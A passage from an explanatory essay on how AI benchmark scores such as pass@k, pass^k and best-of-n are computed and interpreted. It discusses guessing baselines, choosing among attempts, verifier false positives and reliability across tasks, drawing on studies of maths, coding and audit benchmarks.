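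High thresholds are more useful to such a person but take many more attempts to check. Even if an agent never fails during testing, an evaluator needs 14 attempts to show with 95% confidence that its success rate on a task is above 80%. Showing that it is above 99% takes 299 attempts, and 99.9% takes nearly 3,000. Six runs per task, as in METR's tests, provide little evidence of reliability on any one task, because an agent with an 80% success rate succeeds on all six about a quarter of the time.

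### The same rate under different conditions

A stated success rate also means little without the conditions under which it was measured, including the scoring rule. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a model whose score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, had fallen to 25% after further training. The model often gave the correct answer but kept writing, because the training had omitted the signal that teaches a model when to stop. After they restored it, the score rose to 66%. The low score was quite misleading about the model's reasoning, although it accurately measured what the scoring program would accept.

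Differences between test tasks and real work can be larger still. METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can check the results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam compared horizons estimated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' work. He found that the METR-based estimates at an 80% success rate were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The internal horizons were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, according to Faisal.

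If these ratios are roughly right, the kind of task affects the horizon more than the choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate, which changed GPT-5's horizon by a factor of five and a half. The ratios depend on an extrapolation, because Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index, and he also adjusted the OpenAI figure. METR warns against reading its horizons as the length of job an AI can take over. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knows the project would be faster.

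Some work also has no agreed test of success. In one task in METR's November update, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use, and METR staff judged the results. Faisal reports that none was good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close. A success rate for such work depends on the judges' standard, and two groups of experts might choose quite different standards.

### Reporting the whole curve

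Supporters of a stated success rate can avoid choosing one threshold by publishing Cover@τ for every τ from 0 to 1. Each reader can then look up the result for the success rate that matters to them. A single cutoff no longer separates tasks solved 79% of the time from those solved 81% of the time, and readers can distinguish a model that is consistent on a few tasks from one that is erratic on many.

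The other scores can also be calculated from this curve if attempts are independent. The area under it is pass@1. Pass@k and pass^k are weighted averages of its height:

- pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ
- pass^k = ∫ kτ^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. For pass@8, half of the weight falls on values of τ below about 0.08, so the score mostly reflects how many tasks the model solves at least occasionally. For pass^8, half falls above about 0.92, so the score mostly reflects how many it solves nearly every time. On this view, people who disagree about which rule to use are disagreeing about which end of the curve to look at, and publishing the whole curve gives both sides the information they need.

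A majority vote is the exception, because the curve doesn't record how the wrong answers are distributed.

The ends of the curve are also the hardest parts to measure. Half of the weight in pass@1,000 falls on success rates below about 0.07%, or one success in roughly 1,400 attempts. Twenty attempts per task are too few to distinguish that rate from zero, or a 99.9% success rate from a perfect one.

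## Whether a rare success is skill or luck

Evaluators can measure a success rate of one in a thousand and still disagree about what it means. If k is large enough, pass@k will probably count the task as solved. A sceptic will call the one success a fluke and say that the model can't do the task. Philosophers have argued about the same kind of case in people.

### Darts, dice and random tokens

In 1975, Anthony Kenny gave the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and can't do it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Kenny uses this case to argue against the principle that anyone who does something is able to do it. Pass@k relies on that principle, so if Kenny is right, one success doesn't prove an ability.

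Kenny also points out that he can, on request, pick a card that is either red or black, but he can't pick a red one on request, or a black one. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about a four-option question can always include the right answer by naming all four options, without being able to say which is right. A high pass@k may show only that a model's attempts cover the likely answers.

Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, because it happened. Intentional ability also requires some control over the result. Pass@k measures simple ability, and its supporters could accept that description. They could add that philosophers disagree about how much control intentional ability requires, and that at least one, Matthew Mandelkern, objects to the idea that there is an intentional sense of ability.

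*Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness* (Kikkert 2022) explains control as success that would survive slight changes in the circumstances. A high chance of success is not enough for control. A fair die lands on a number below six 83% of the time, but nobody who rolls one is exercising an ability to get those numbers. Extra attempts improve the odds without adding control. Someone who rolls the die 20 times has a 97% chance of getting at least one six, but has no more influence over each roll than someone who rolls it once.

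This condition rules out too much when applied strictly to language models. Kikkert requires success in all of the very nearest scenarios. If a different random draw of tokens counts as a very near scenario, even a model that succeeds on 99% of attempts never exercises an ability. A more useful question is which parts of an attempt depended on luck. Suppose a model chooses the right approach to a problem once in a hundred attempts, but then nearly always carries it out correctly. Only the choice of approach was lucky, whereas the darts player's throw has no later part that the player reliably gets right.

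The most extreme case is Harding and Sharadin's UNIFORM, an imagined model that ignores its input and draws every token at random, with all tokens equally likely. Since UNIFORM could produce any text a language model produces, its pass@k approaches 100% on every task as k grows. Yet Harding and Sharadin think it has very few abilities.

UNIFORM's score at a given k depends mainly on how long a correct answer has to be. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has a 63% chance of producing a particular one-token answer within 100,000 attempts. Its chance of producing a particular 100-token program in one attempt is 1 in 10^500, and would still be negligible if a vast number of other programs were also correct. So pass@k is weak evidence of ability when k is close to the number of tries a guesser would need, and much stronger evidence when k is far below it.

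### What a guesser would score

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, makes a similar argument with dice in his January 2026 blog post *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. If rolling a 20 on a twenty-sided die counts as a pass, the die has a pass@25 of 72% and a pass@100 of 99.4%. Brooker concludes that a fairly low k can make anything look good, and that people should use pass@k rarely and justify it each time. He accepts it for simple tasks that have a reliable check and where nobody has to wait through the failures.

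The same formula gives the scores of someone who answers benchmark questions at random, with 1,000 possible answers to each AIME problem.

| Attempts (k) | Four-option question | AIME problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 99% | 1.6% |
| 32 | 99.99% | 3.2% |
| 128 | over 99.99% | 12% |
| 1,024 | over 99.99% | 64% |

Pass@k is nearly useless for multiple-choice questions, so some evaluators remove them. *ProxyThinker* (2025) used a version of MathVision, a set of math problems with images, and kept only the 114 problems without answer options. Yue and colleagues also removed multiple-choice questions from their image benchmarks.

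*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports pass@32 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond for four small models, before and after several kinds of training. The scores ranged from 50% to 85%, all worse than picking letters at random if the models saw the usual four options. A model can score below chance because it often repeats the same wrong answer, while a random guesser soon tries every option. Improvements in pass@32 are therefore hard to interpret. One model scored 77% with the new training method and 67% with standard reinforcement learning. The new method is meant to make a model's attempts more varied, so the extra 10 points could come from more varied guesses rather than a better grasp of science.

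On AIME, guessing is a problem only at large k, which some studies use. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems, a random guesser would solve about 19. Yue and colleagues reported AIME24 totals of 23 problems for a base model and 19 for its trained version, so these totals can't show by themselves that either model was reasoning. But neither model was picking numbers at random, and models that keep repeating the same wrong answers get fewer lucky hits than a random guesser would.

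Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* how a small range of answers can inflate a real model's score. They used probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Before reinforcement training, the model solved every problem at least once when given 8,192 attempts. On a second set of problems, which differed from the training problems, it beat the reinforcement-trained versions at large k. But its score fell sharply when Dragoi and colleagues counted only problems it solved on at least 2.5% of attempts.

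### Tasks that resist guessing

A model that writes a correct 200-line program in 5% of its attempts is doing far better than chance, because random text would practically never pass the tests. Brooker's arithmetic is the same for this model as for a die that passes 5% of the time purely by chance, so it shows that a high pass@k can hide a low success rate, but not that the successes were luck.

Yue and colleagues regard pass@k as a reliable measure for code because passing all the unit tests by guesswork is nearly impossible. Guesses are more likely to pass if there are few tests, or if the program only has to print "yes" or "no". Formal proofs protect better against lucky guesses because a proof checker examines every step and rejects an invalid argument even if its conclusion is true.

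*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates benchmarks from 0 to 3 on how easily an agent could guess its way to a good score. Tasks that require working code or precise decimal numbers get 0. A benchmark gets 1, for a minimal problem, if guesses would pass less than about 10% of the time, and 2 or 3 if they would pass more often. These thresholds are reasonable for single attempts, but Brooker's die would get a rating of 1 despite its pass@100 of 99.4%. Anyone reporting pass@k therefore needs to calculate the guesser's score at that k.

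### Checking the reasoning by hand

Yue and colleagues knew that guessing could inflate their mathematics scores, so they checked the GSM8K problems that each model answered correctly at least once but in under 5% of its attempts. They read every solution to these problems that ended in the right answer. At least one solution was sound for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25.

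For AIME24, the researchers removed problems that looked easy to guess. They asked the base model many times for answers without any written reasoning, and dropped each problem that it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. On the 18 of 30 problems that remained, the base model still caught up with the trained one as k grew. The base model had solved seven of the 18 only rarely. One of the seven was too ambiguous to judge because the solution skipped steps, but the model had produced at least one sound solution for five of the other six. The trained model did so for four out of six. On mathematical problems with images, both models did so for seven out of eight.

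The samples are tiny, but they show no sign that luck helped the base model more than the trained one. Looking for one sound solution per problem is appropriate because pass@k needs only one real success. However, the checks do not show what share of all correct answers came from sound reasoning.

Deciding whether a solution is sound can be difficult too. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's AIME24 solutions as examples of correct reasoning. One is for a problem about the possessions of 900 residents of a town. The model finds the right method after several false starts, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 to twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so its answer of 73 is correct. Finding the method took some skill, but the model was lucky to get the right number.

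### Counting only sound solutions

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoT-Pass@K, a metric that counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.) It uses the usual pass@k estimator with this stricter count of successes. For example, if 4 of 128 attempts reach the right answer but only one of these has sound reasoning, pass@32 is 69% and CoT-Pass@32 is 25%.

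Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as k grew, which matches the main result of Yue and colleagues. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Wen and colleagues conclude that the training improved reasoning, and that pass@k didn't show the improvement because it counted the base model's right answers even when the reasoning was bad. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier sets, and it had none on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

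The base model sometimes reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. In a problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, it wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and still got the correct answer, 480. For a problem about a tetrahedron, it set up a calculation with several errors, never finished it, and gave 104, which was also correct. In a thousand attempts, the model could easily have guessed 104, but it might also have seen the answer in its training data. The results on AIME 2025 are better evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data was collected.

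There were far too many solutions for people to read, so an 8-billion-parameter model judged each one three times. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and reported results under three rules, which required at least one, a majority, or all three of the verdicts to be favourable. Repeating the judgement helps with random mistakes, but not when the model misses the same error every time.

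A later audit, *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), found this kind of weakness by planting errors in solutions' reasoning and, separately, in their final answers. The judges responded mainly to whether the reasoning agreed with the answer. They did not reliably detect errors in the steps, and the judge Wen and colleagues used also approved most of the wrong answers. The audit also found that the average difference between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k fell from 19.7 points in one generation of models to 4.1 in the next. With a judge like this, the two scores have to converge once most answers are right.

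This makes the result on AIME less convincing. A judge that looks for agreement between reasoning and answer would reject the tetrahedron solution, but it might accept a tidy solution with a false step. Some of the trained model's advantage could therefore come from more orderly writing. Orderly writing is unlikely to explain all of it, because Wen and colleagues read the base model's solutions themselves and found serious mistakes.

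The two studies' findings are also compatible, even though their conclusions seem to conflict. Yue and colleagues found that a base model usually produces at least one sound solution to a problem it rarely solves, and Wen and colleagues found that sound solutions are more common after training.

Results on code could help separate skill from luck, because lucky guesses matter much less there. Yue and colleagues found that the base model overtook the trained one on programming problems too, so guessing probably can't explain the whole effect in mathematics. But Wen and colleagues cite another team that found a lasting gain from reinforcement learning on recent programming problems and took this as a sign that the base model was guessing.

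### How large k should be

Le and colleagues advise keeping k between 2 and 32, because a larger k increasingly rewards repeated guessing. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) uses k = 16 for programming and for moderately difficult mathematics problems, but k = 128 for AIME, on the grounds that very hard problems need more attempts to show what a method can solve.

On AIME, there is a case for both 32 and 128 tries. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time, five times the rate of random guessing, has a pass@32 of 15% and a pass@128 of 47%, so 32 tries would usually produce no correct answer. But going from 32 to 128 also raises a random guesser's score from 3% to 12%.

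The suitable range of k depends on the benchmark, because the guesser's score depends on the number of possible answers. An evaluator who wants to keep that score below 5% can use up to 51 attempts on AIME, but on a test with four options per question, even one attempt exceeds the limit. For long programs and formal proofs, guessing places no practical limit on k, so the evaluator can choose it based on cost or the number of attempts a user would make.

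### Testing a particular success

The number of successes is often more informative than whether there was one. On an AIME problem, 1,024 random guesses produce about one correct answer on average, and five or more only about 0.4% of the time. Five correct answers would be good evidence that a model is not picking numbers at random. It could still be making educated guesses, for example by estimating roughly how large the answer should be. Asking the model for answers without reasoning, as Yue and colleagues did, gives a more realistic estimate of how often it would guess correctly.

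If there are only one or two successes, someone has to read them. A long and sound solution is strong evidence of skill even if the other 1,023 attempts failed, because a model is very unlikely to get 20 connected steps right by chance. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) gives an automatic way to flag likely guesses when nobody can read the solutions. It estimates the model's chance of reaching the right answer from different points in its written reasoning. If that chance stays low and then jumps just before the end, the answer was probably a guess. Flagging these late jumps on AIME 2025 showed that lucky guesses can greatly inflate pass@k.

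Sound reasoning and a high success rate can both come from memory. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who reliably tells Ming vases from forgeries, but only because he has already seen all of them with their labels. Testing him on new vases would reveal that he relies on memory. For a mathematics problem, an evaluator can change the numbers so the remembered answer is wrong, then check whether the model still succeeds more often than it would by guessing.

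Failure on a single changed version of a problem is weak evidence that the original success was luck. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 attempts at a changed version to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. The change can also affect the difficulty. In an example from Le and colleagues, a model used a different method for each of four wordings of the same compound interest question. All four methods worked, but on a harder problem some wordings might lead the model to a method that fails.

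## Whether choosing among attempts is part of the capability

A rare success can be sound and still be useless to someone who can't pick it out from the failures. This was one of the arguments for majority voting. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) describes pass@k as an upper bound that nobody can reach in practice without an oracle, a selector that already knows the right answer. If the benchmark's answer key does the selecting, the score doesn't describe a system that anyone could usefully run.

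A one-success-in-k score is much closer to real use if software can pick out a correct attempt without the answer key, as a proof checker can. Two people who agree about the result of every attempt may still disagree about whether the model can do the task, because only one of them counts choosing among the attempts as part of the task.

### Producing an answer and finding it

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage, how often at least one attempt is correct, from precision, how well a system can identify the correct attempts. The models it tested are now old. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43%.

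They also sampled up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage was 82.9% with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000. They tried three ways of choosing an answer without the answer key: a majority vote, the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those ratings. The method that improved most between 100 and 10,000 attempts rose from 40.5% to 41.4%. Brown and colleagues say in one passage that selection levels off at about 100 attempts, and in another that it does so at several hundred.

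At 10,000 attempts, the gap between coverage and that method was 57 percentage points. On 57% of the problems, then, the model had written the right answer at least once but the selector submitted a wrong one. The gap had been 42 points at 100 attempts, and it grew because coverage rose while the selector's score barely changed.

Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, which no selector could be expected to recognise. To check, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct answers to the easier school problems of GSM8K and found sound reasoning in 96. Even on problems that the model rarely got right, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, and three of the other four were for a problem with a mistake in its answer key. So on GSM8K, at least, most of the correct answers checked came with sound reasoning that a better selector could have used to identify them.

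SWE-bench Lite has no such gap, because the same tests choose the attempt and grade it. The 56% applies to a programmer's work only if tests for the fix exist before the fix is written. The tests also gave inconsistent results for 11.3% of the issues when run repeatedly on the same code, and over 250 attempts a faulty program has many chances to pass by luck. Removing these issues made little difference to the overall result.

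### Why false positives put a ceiling on resampling

A verifier is anything that checks whether an attempt is correct, and a false positive is a wrong attempt that it accepts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows why false positives limit a system that keeps trying until an attempt passes.

They give a simplified model with numbers taken from Llama 3.1 8B on short programming problems. On easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, an attempt is correct 87% of the time. On hard tasks it is correct 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and reject 75% of the wrong ones. On a hard task:

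1. The 13% of attempts that are correct all pass.
2. Of the 87% that are wrong, a quarter pass as well, which is about 22% of all attempts.
3. About 35% of attempts therefore pass, and only 37% of those are correct.
4. If an attempt fails the tests, the system makes another with the same odds. The first program to pass is still correct only 37% of the time, however many attempts came before it.

On easy tasks, 96% of the programs that pass are correct. Averaged over both kinds of task, accuracy can never exceed about 72%. With a limit on the number of attempts, the results are:

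| Attempts allowed | pass@k | Submits a correct program | Submits a wrong program | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 3 | 72% | 67% | 21% | 12% |
| 10 | 90% | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 72% | 28% | 0% |

Wrong submissions become more common because the easy tasks are finished early, leaving mostly hard ones for later attempts. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit here is two attempts, because a third would add 2.8 correct programs and 3.9 wrong ones per 100 tasks.

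Stroebl and colleagues found the same problem in real programs when they used a benchmark's ordinary tests to choose among attempts and a much larger set of tests to grade them. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more of these false positives, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

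The ceiling depends on how reliably the verifier rejects wrong answers. If the tests in the example rejected 99% of wrong programs, the ceiling would rise from 72% to 97%. A proof checker that accepts only valid proofs imposes no ceiling.

### Best-of-n and AlphaCode's ten submissions

In best-of-n, a system makes n attempts, a selector scores them, and the system submits the one with the highest score. The selector may be a separate model trained on graded answers, like the one behind o1's 93% on AIME, or the same model scoring its own attempts. Unlike a verifier that can reject every attempt, the selector always picks one, even if all n are wrong.

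When a system makes n attempts and submits one, only the submitted attempt counts, so its score can't exceed pass@n. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits this score into coverage multiplied by conversion. Coverage is the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt, and conversion is the share of those tasks on which the system submits a correct attempt. If coverage is 80% with 16 attempts and conversion is 75%, pass@16 is 80% and best-of-16 is 60%.

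DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, used a rule that lies between the two. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, call it n@k: the system generates k programs but may submit only n of them, and the problem counts as solved if any of the n passes the hidden tests. They set n at 10 to imitate the penalty that contests impose for wrong submissions. AlphaCode chose its ten in four steps:

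1. Generate up to a million programs for the problem.
2. Run them on the example tests in the problem statement and discard those that fail, which removes about 99%.
3. Run the rest on new inputs written by a second model, and group the programs that give the same outputs.
4. Submit one program from each group, starting with the largest.

The third and fourth steps amount to a vote over programs, in which two programs agree if they behave the same way on the new inputs. With a million samples per problem, AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the validation problems with this grouping and 31.8% without it.

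In this notation, pass@k is k@k, because every program may be submitted. If k were a million, selection would depend entirely on the hidden tests. Under AlphaCode's rule, the system must first narrow the million programs to ten, using information that human competitors also have, and the hidden tests are applied only to those ten. A competitor could use such a system in a real contest. Outside a contest, a user might be left with ten programs and no hidden tests to show which of them work.

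### How well models choose now

Current models could still gain much from choosing well among their attempts. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4, pass@5 is higher than pass@1 by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1, according to *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026).

In contest programming, a simple selection rule can find a correct program in nearly every set of attempts that contains one. Yang and colleagues had five low-priced models each write three programs per problem for 100 problems, giving 500 sets of three. At least one program was correct in 457 sets. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples gave a correct submission in 453 of them. When each model instead read its three programs and picked one, only 376 submissions were correct, mainly because the model often failed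 to return a usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437.

The choice was easier than the score of 453 out of 457 makes it look, because all three programs were correct in 359 of the sets. In the 98 sets that mixed correct and incorrect programs, the public examples led to a correct one 94 times. That is still an excellent result, but the selector had only three candidates each time and never had to find one good program among hundreds.

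Mathematics problems come with no public examples. On 292 sets of three answers, the models' own judgement (again with the first answer as a fallback) produced 186 correct submissions and a majority vote produced 182, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing among answers to factual questions is harder still, because a model can't work out a forgotten fact by checking its steps. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-14B answered each question in the quiz set TriviaQA 32 times. Coverage was 87.9%, while a majority vote reached 77.1% and a selector that read the model's internal activity reached 77.8%. With two attempts, the gap between coverage and selection was only 2.4 points.

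Both *V1* (2026) and Buvanesh and colleagues found that a model judges answers more accurately when it compares them side by side than when it scores each one alone. Buvanesh and colleagues' method divides the answers into random groups of four, has the model score the answers in each group together, then reshuffles and repeats. With 128 answers per problem, it beat the best earlier method they tested by up to 7 points, but still averaged 14.3 points below pass@128 across two fairly small models and sets of mathematics, puzzle and coding problems. With the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task, it levelled off about 9 points below pass@8.

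Buvanesh and colleagues explain why more judging doesn't close the gap. A judge may rank a wrong answer above a right one by chance, and averaging many judgements removes such errors. But a judge may also consistently rank a particular wrong answer above the right one, and averaging then only makes the wrong ranking more certain, just as extra votes do when many attempts share one mistake. The researchers estimate that consistent errors make up 91% to 99% of the ranking errors that remain after very extensive judging. In an early test, using a different model as the judge reduced these consistent errors.

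The best selectors on agent tasks also fall short of the oracle. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2 with a tournament in which a model compares attempts in pairs. The selector uses the probabilities the model gives to 20 possible scores, instead of only the most likely score, which often produces ties. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, this raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. An oracle choosing from every attempt on the benchmark's public leaderboard would reach 98.9%. That pool is very broad, so the 12-point difference overstates what a better selector could add for any one system.

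Selection has clearly improved at a given number of attempts, but the gap still widens as attempts are added, except where good tests are available. The 57-point gap reported in 2024 can't be compared directly with recent gaps of around 10 points, because it came from 10,000 attempts with an older model and simple selectors, while the recent figures come from between 8 and 128 attempts.

### The model or the whole system

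The philosopher Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps separate the claims involved. An agent's narrow abilities depend only on its internal makeup, so exact duplicates have the same ones. Wide abilities also depend on the agent's surroundings. If two identical swimmers are in different places, one beside a lake and one in a desert, only the swimmer beside the lake has the wide ability to swim.

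A language model's internal constitution is its parameters, and its surroundings include test suites, proof checkers, separate selectors and software libraries. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93 of the 100 programming problems in Yang and colleagues' test. When they installed a missing library and reran the same programs, the count rose to 99, although the model's narrow abilities had not changed.

Pass@k with an answer key is evidence of a narrow ability to produce solutions, but weak evidence of a wide ability to deliver them, because users don't have the key. Best-of-n with a separate selector measures a wide ability. When a model judges its own answers, however, it uses the same parameters to recognise a good answer as to produce one. A model that writes a correct proof and then prefers a wrong one therefore has a narrow limitation too, which pass@k does not detect.

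There is a good case for crediting the whole system, including the step that chooses among attempts. Users receive its final answer, and the discarded drafts matter to them only because they add cost and delay. A mathematician who throws away nine bad ideas gets full credit for the tenth. Reasoning models try several approaches and check them within a single attempt, so it would be odd to credit a model for choosing among four ideas in one long response but not among four separate responses. Even a single attempt needs software to sample the tokens, so no score measures the model's parameters alone.

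The main objection is that the selector may be responsible for the success. Harding and Sharadin's UNIFORM, which outputs random tokens, would eventually prove any provable theorem if a proof checker sorted its output, but the success would be due entirely to the checker. Real cases are less extreme. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined the ratings of many imperfect judges to choose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The system averaged 87.7% on a group of reasoning and mathematics tests, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at 86.7%. This doesn't make Llama as capable as o3-mini, since someone who downloads Llama doesn't get the judges with it.

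A system's score also may not show how much it costs to run. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 problems with one attempt at each and 52 when it chose among three of its own answers. Choosing among three answers cost $0.176 per problem at DeepSeek's peak prices. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt at each, for $0.103 per problem.

These objections are reasons to name the system, but they don't show that it can't do the task. If a system selects among its attempts without the answer key, its score is valid but should be credited to that system. Yang and colleagues likewise attribute their results to a stated configuration rather than to the model itself.

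### What developers would need to disclose

Most of the dispute would disappear if developers published a few more things with each score, besides k and the compute used:

- how many of the k attempts the system submitted for grading
- what did the choosing, and whether it had access to the answer key, hidden tests or only what a user would have
- what the system submits if the selector fails to choose
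- the price per task, including the cost of selection
- pass@1, the score after selection and pass@k, all for the same model and tasks.

The last item shows where a system falls short. If pass@k is low, a better selector can't help much. If pass@k is high but the score after selection is low, the model produces correct answers that the system then discards. Developers often can't report pass@k for agents that act on a live system, because when an agent chooses among several plans and carries out only one, there is no record of whether the others would have worked.

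Disclosing how attempts were selected would show which claims a score supports, though it wouldn't settle how to use the word "can". A pass@k score that relies on the answer key to pick out a correct attempt supports the claim that "the model sometimes produces a correct solution". To claim that "the system solves the task", a report needs a score based on a selection method that a user could also run.

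## How far apart the rules come out, and what that does to apparent progress

For the same model and tasks, pass@1, pass@k and pass^k can be identical or differ by almost 100 percentage points. The reliability gap between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether the model's failures are random, happening on some attempts at a task but not others, or fixed, happening on every attempt at particular tasks.

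### Three benchmarks with the same average

Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 50% on three different benchmarks. On the first, it has a 50% chance of solving each task. On the second, its success rates on individual tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. On the third, it always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half.

| Success rates | pass@1 | pass^2 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
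| All 50% | 50% | 25% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 33% | 89% | 11% |
| Half 100%, half 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first row shows the largest gap possible with a pass@1 of 50%. Tran-Truong and Le (2026) show in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* that when a system's success rate varies across tasks, its pass^k can only be higher, and its pass@k only lower, than if it had the average rate on every task. Putting a published pass@1 into the single-task formulas therefore gives the lowest possible pass^k and the highest possible pass@k.

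Two attempts at each task are enough to tell these patterns apart, because pass^2 differs between them. The correlation between two attempts at the same task puts the difference on a scale:

correlation = (pass^2 − pass@1²) / (pass@1 − pass@1²)

The correlation is 0 if every task has the same success rate and 1 if each task is either always solved or never solved. The middle benchmark has a correlation of one third. Zhao (2026) uses the same quantity in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* for tasks that take people equally long. A high correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the tasks differ in difficulty. Tran-Truong and Le point out that attempts can also agree because they share a prompt template or stored data from earlier runs.

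### Eight attempts at audit work

Real agents fall between the extremes. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 45 tasks of the kind accounting firms give junior auditors. The agent receives the records of an invented company, 179 files on average, and has to complete a spreadsheet that documents one part of the audit. The agent passes only if the spreadsheet meets every applicable criterion, about ten per spreadsheet. Each model attempted each task eight times.

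This grading applies an every-time rule within a single attempt, since the attempt must meet every criterion to pass. Gemini 3.8 Flash met 88% of the criteria but passed 27.5% of its attempts, which is about the pass rate expected if each attempt had to pass ten independent checks, each with an 88% chance of success.

The table shows six of the models. The last three columns count the tasks that each model passed on none, some or all of its eight attempts.

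| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 | Never | Sometimes | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 44% | 6 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 82% | 31% | 8 | 23 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 64% | 18% | 16 | 21 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 13% | 11 | 28 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 58% | 0% | 19 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 44% | 18% | 25 | 12 | 8 |

If Claude Opus 5.5 had a 69% success rate on every task, its pass@8 would be over 99.9% and its pass^8 about 5%, a gap of 95 points. The real gap was 42 points, because the model passed 20 tasks on every attempt and failed six on every attempt. It succeeded on about 59% of its attempts at the other 19. The correlation between its attempts at the same task was 0.57, and all eleven models were between about 0.4 and 0.7, so their failures were roughly halfway between random and always on the same tasks.

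Much of the fixed part came from the type of work. Auditors estimated that three of the eight types would take a person 6 to 12 hours, and the models passed 4%, 8% and 17% of attempts at these. The other five types take 2 to 6 hours, and the models passed between 52% and 95% of attempts. A benchmark that mixes short and long tasks will therefore tend to have a smaller reliability gap than one whose tasks are all about equally hard for the model.

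### How the rankings change

Gemini 3.8 Flash came last of the eleven models at pass@1 and at pass@8, but it tied for third at pass^8. At pass^2 it was already ahead of three models that had beaten it at pass@1. It passed eight tasks on every attempt. Six of these were checks that a company's list of journal entries is complete, one for each of the six companies.

Kimi K3 succeeded slightly more often, on 104 of 360 attempts against 99, but it passed no task on all eight attempts. A split of eight tasks to none is unlikely to be due to chance. The tie for third place means much less, since one more task passed every time would have brought GLM-5.2 level with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

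The ranking at pass@1 also depends on reasoning effort, which the main test set to medium for most models. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra passed 71% of single attempts, slightly more than Claude Opus 5.5 did at medium. That is close to the 76% GPT-6 Astra reached at pass@8 with medium effort. One attempt at maximum effort cost $8.27, while eight at medium cost about $24, and the user would still have to find the one that passed.

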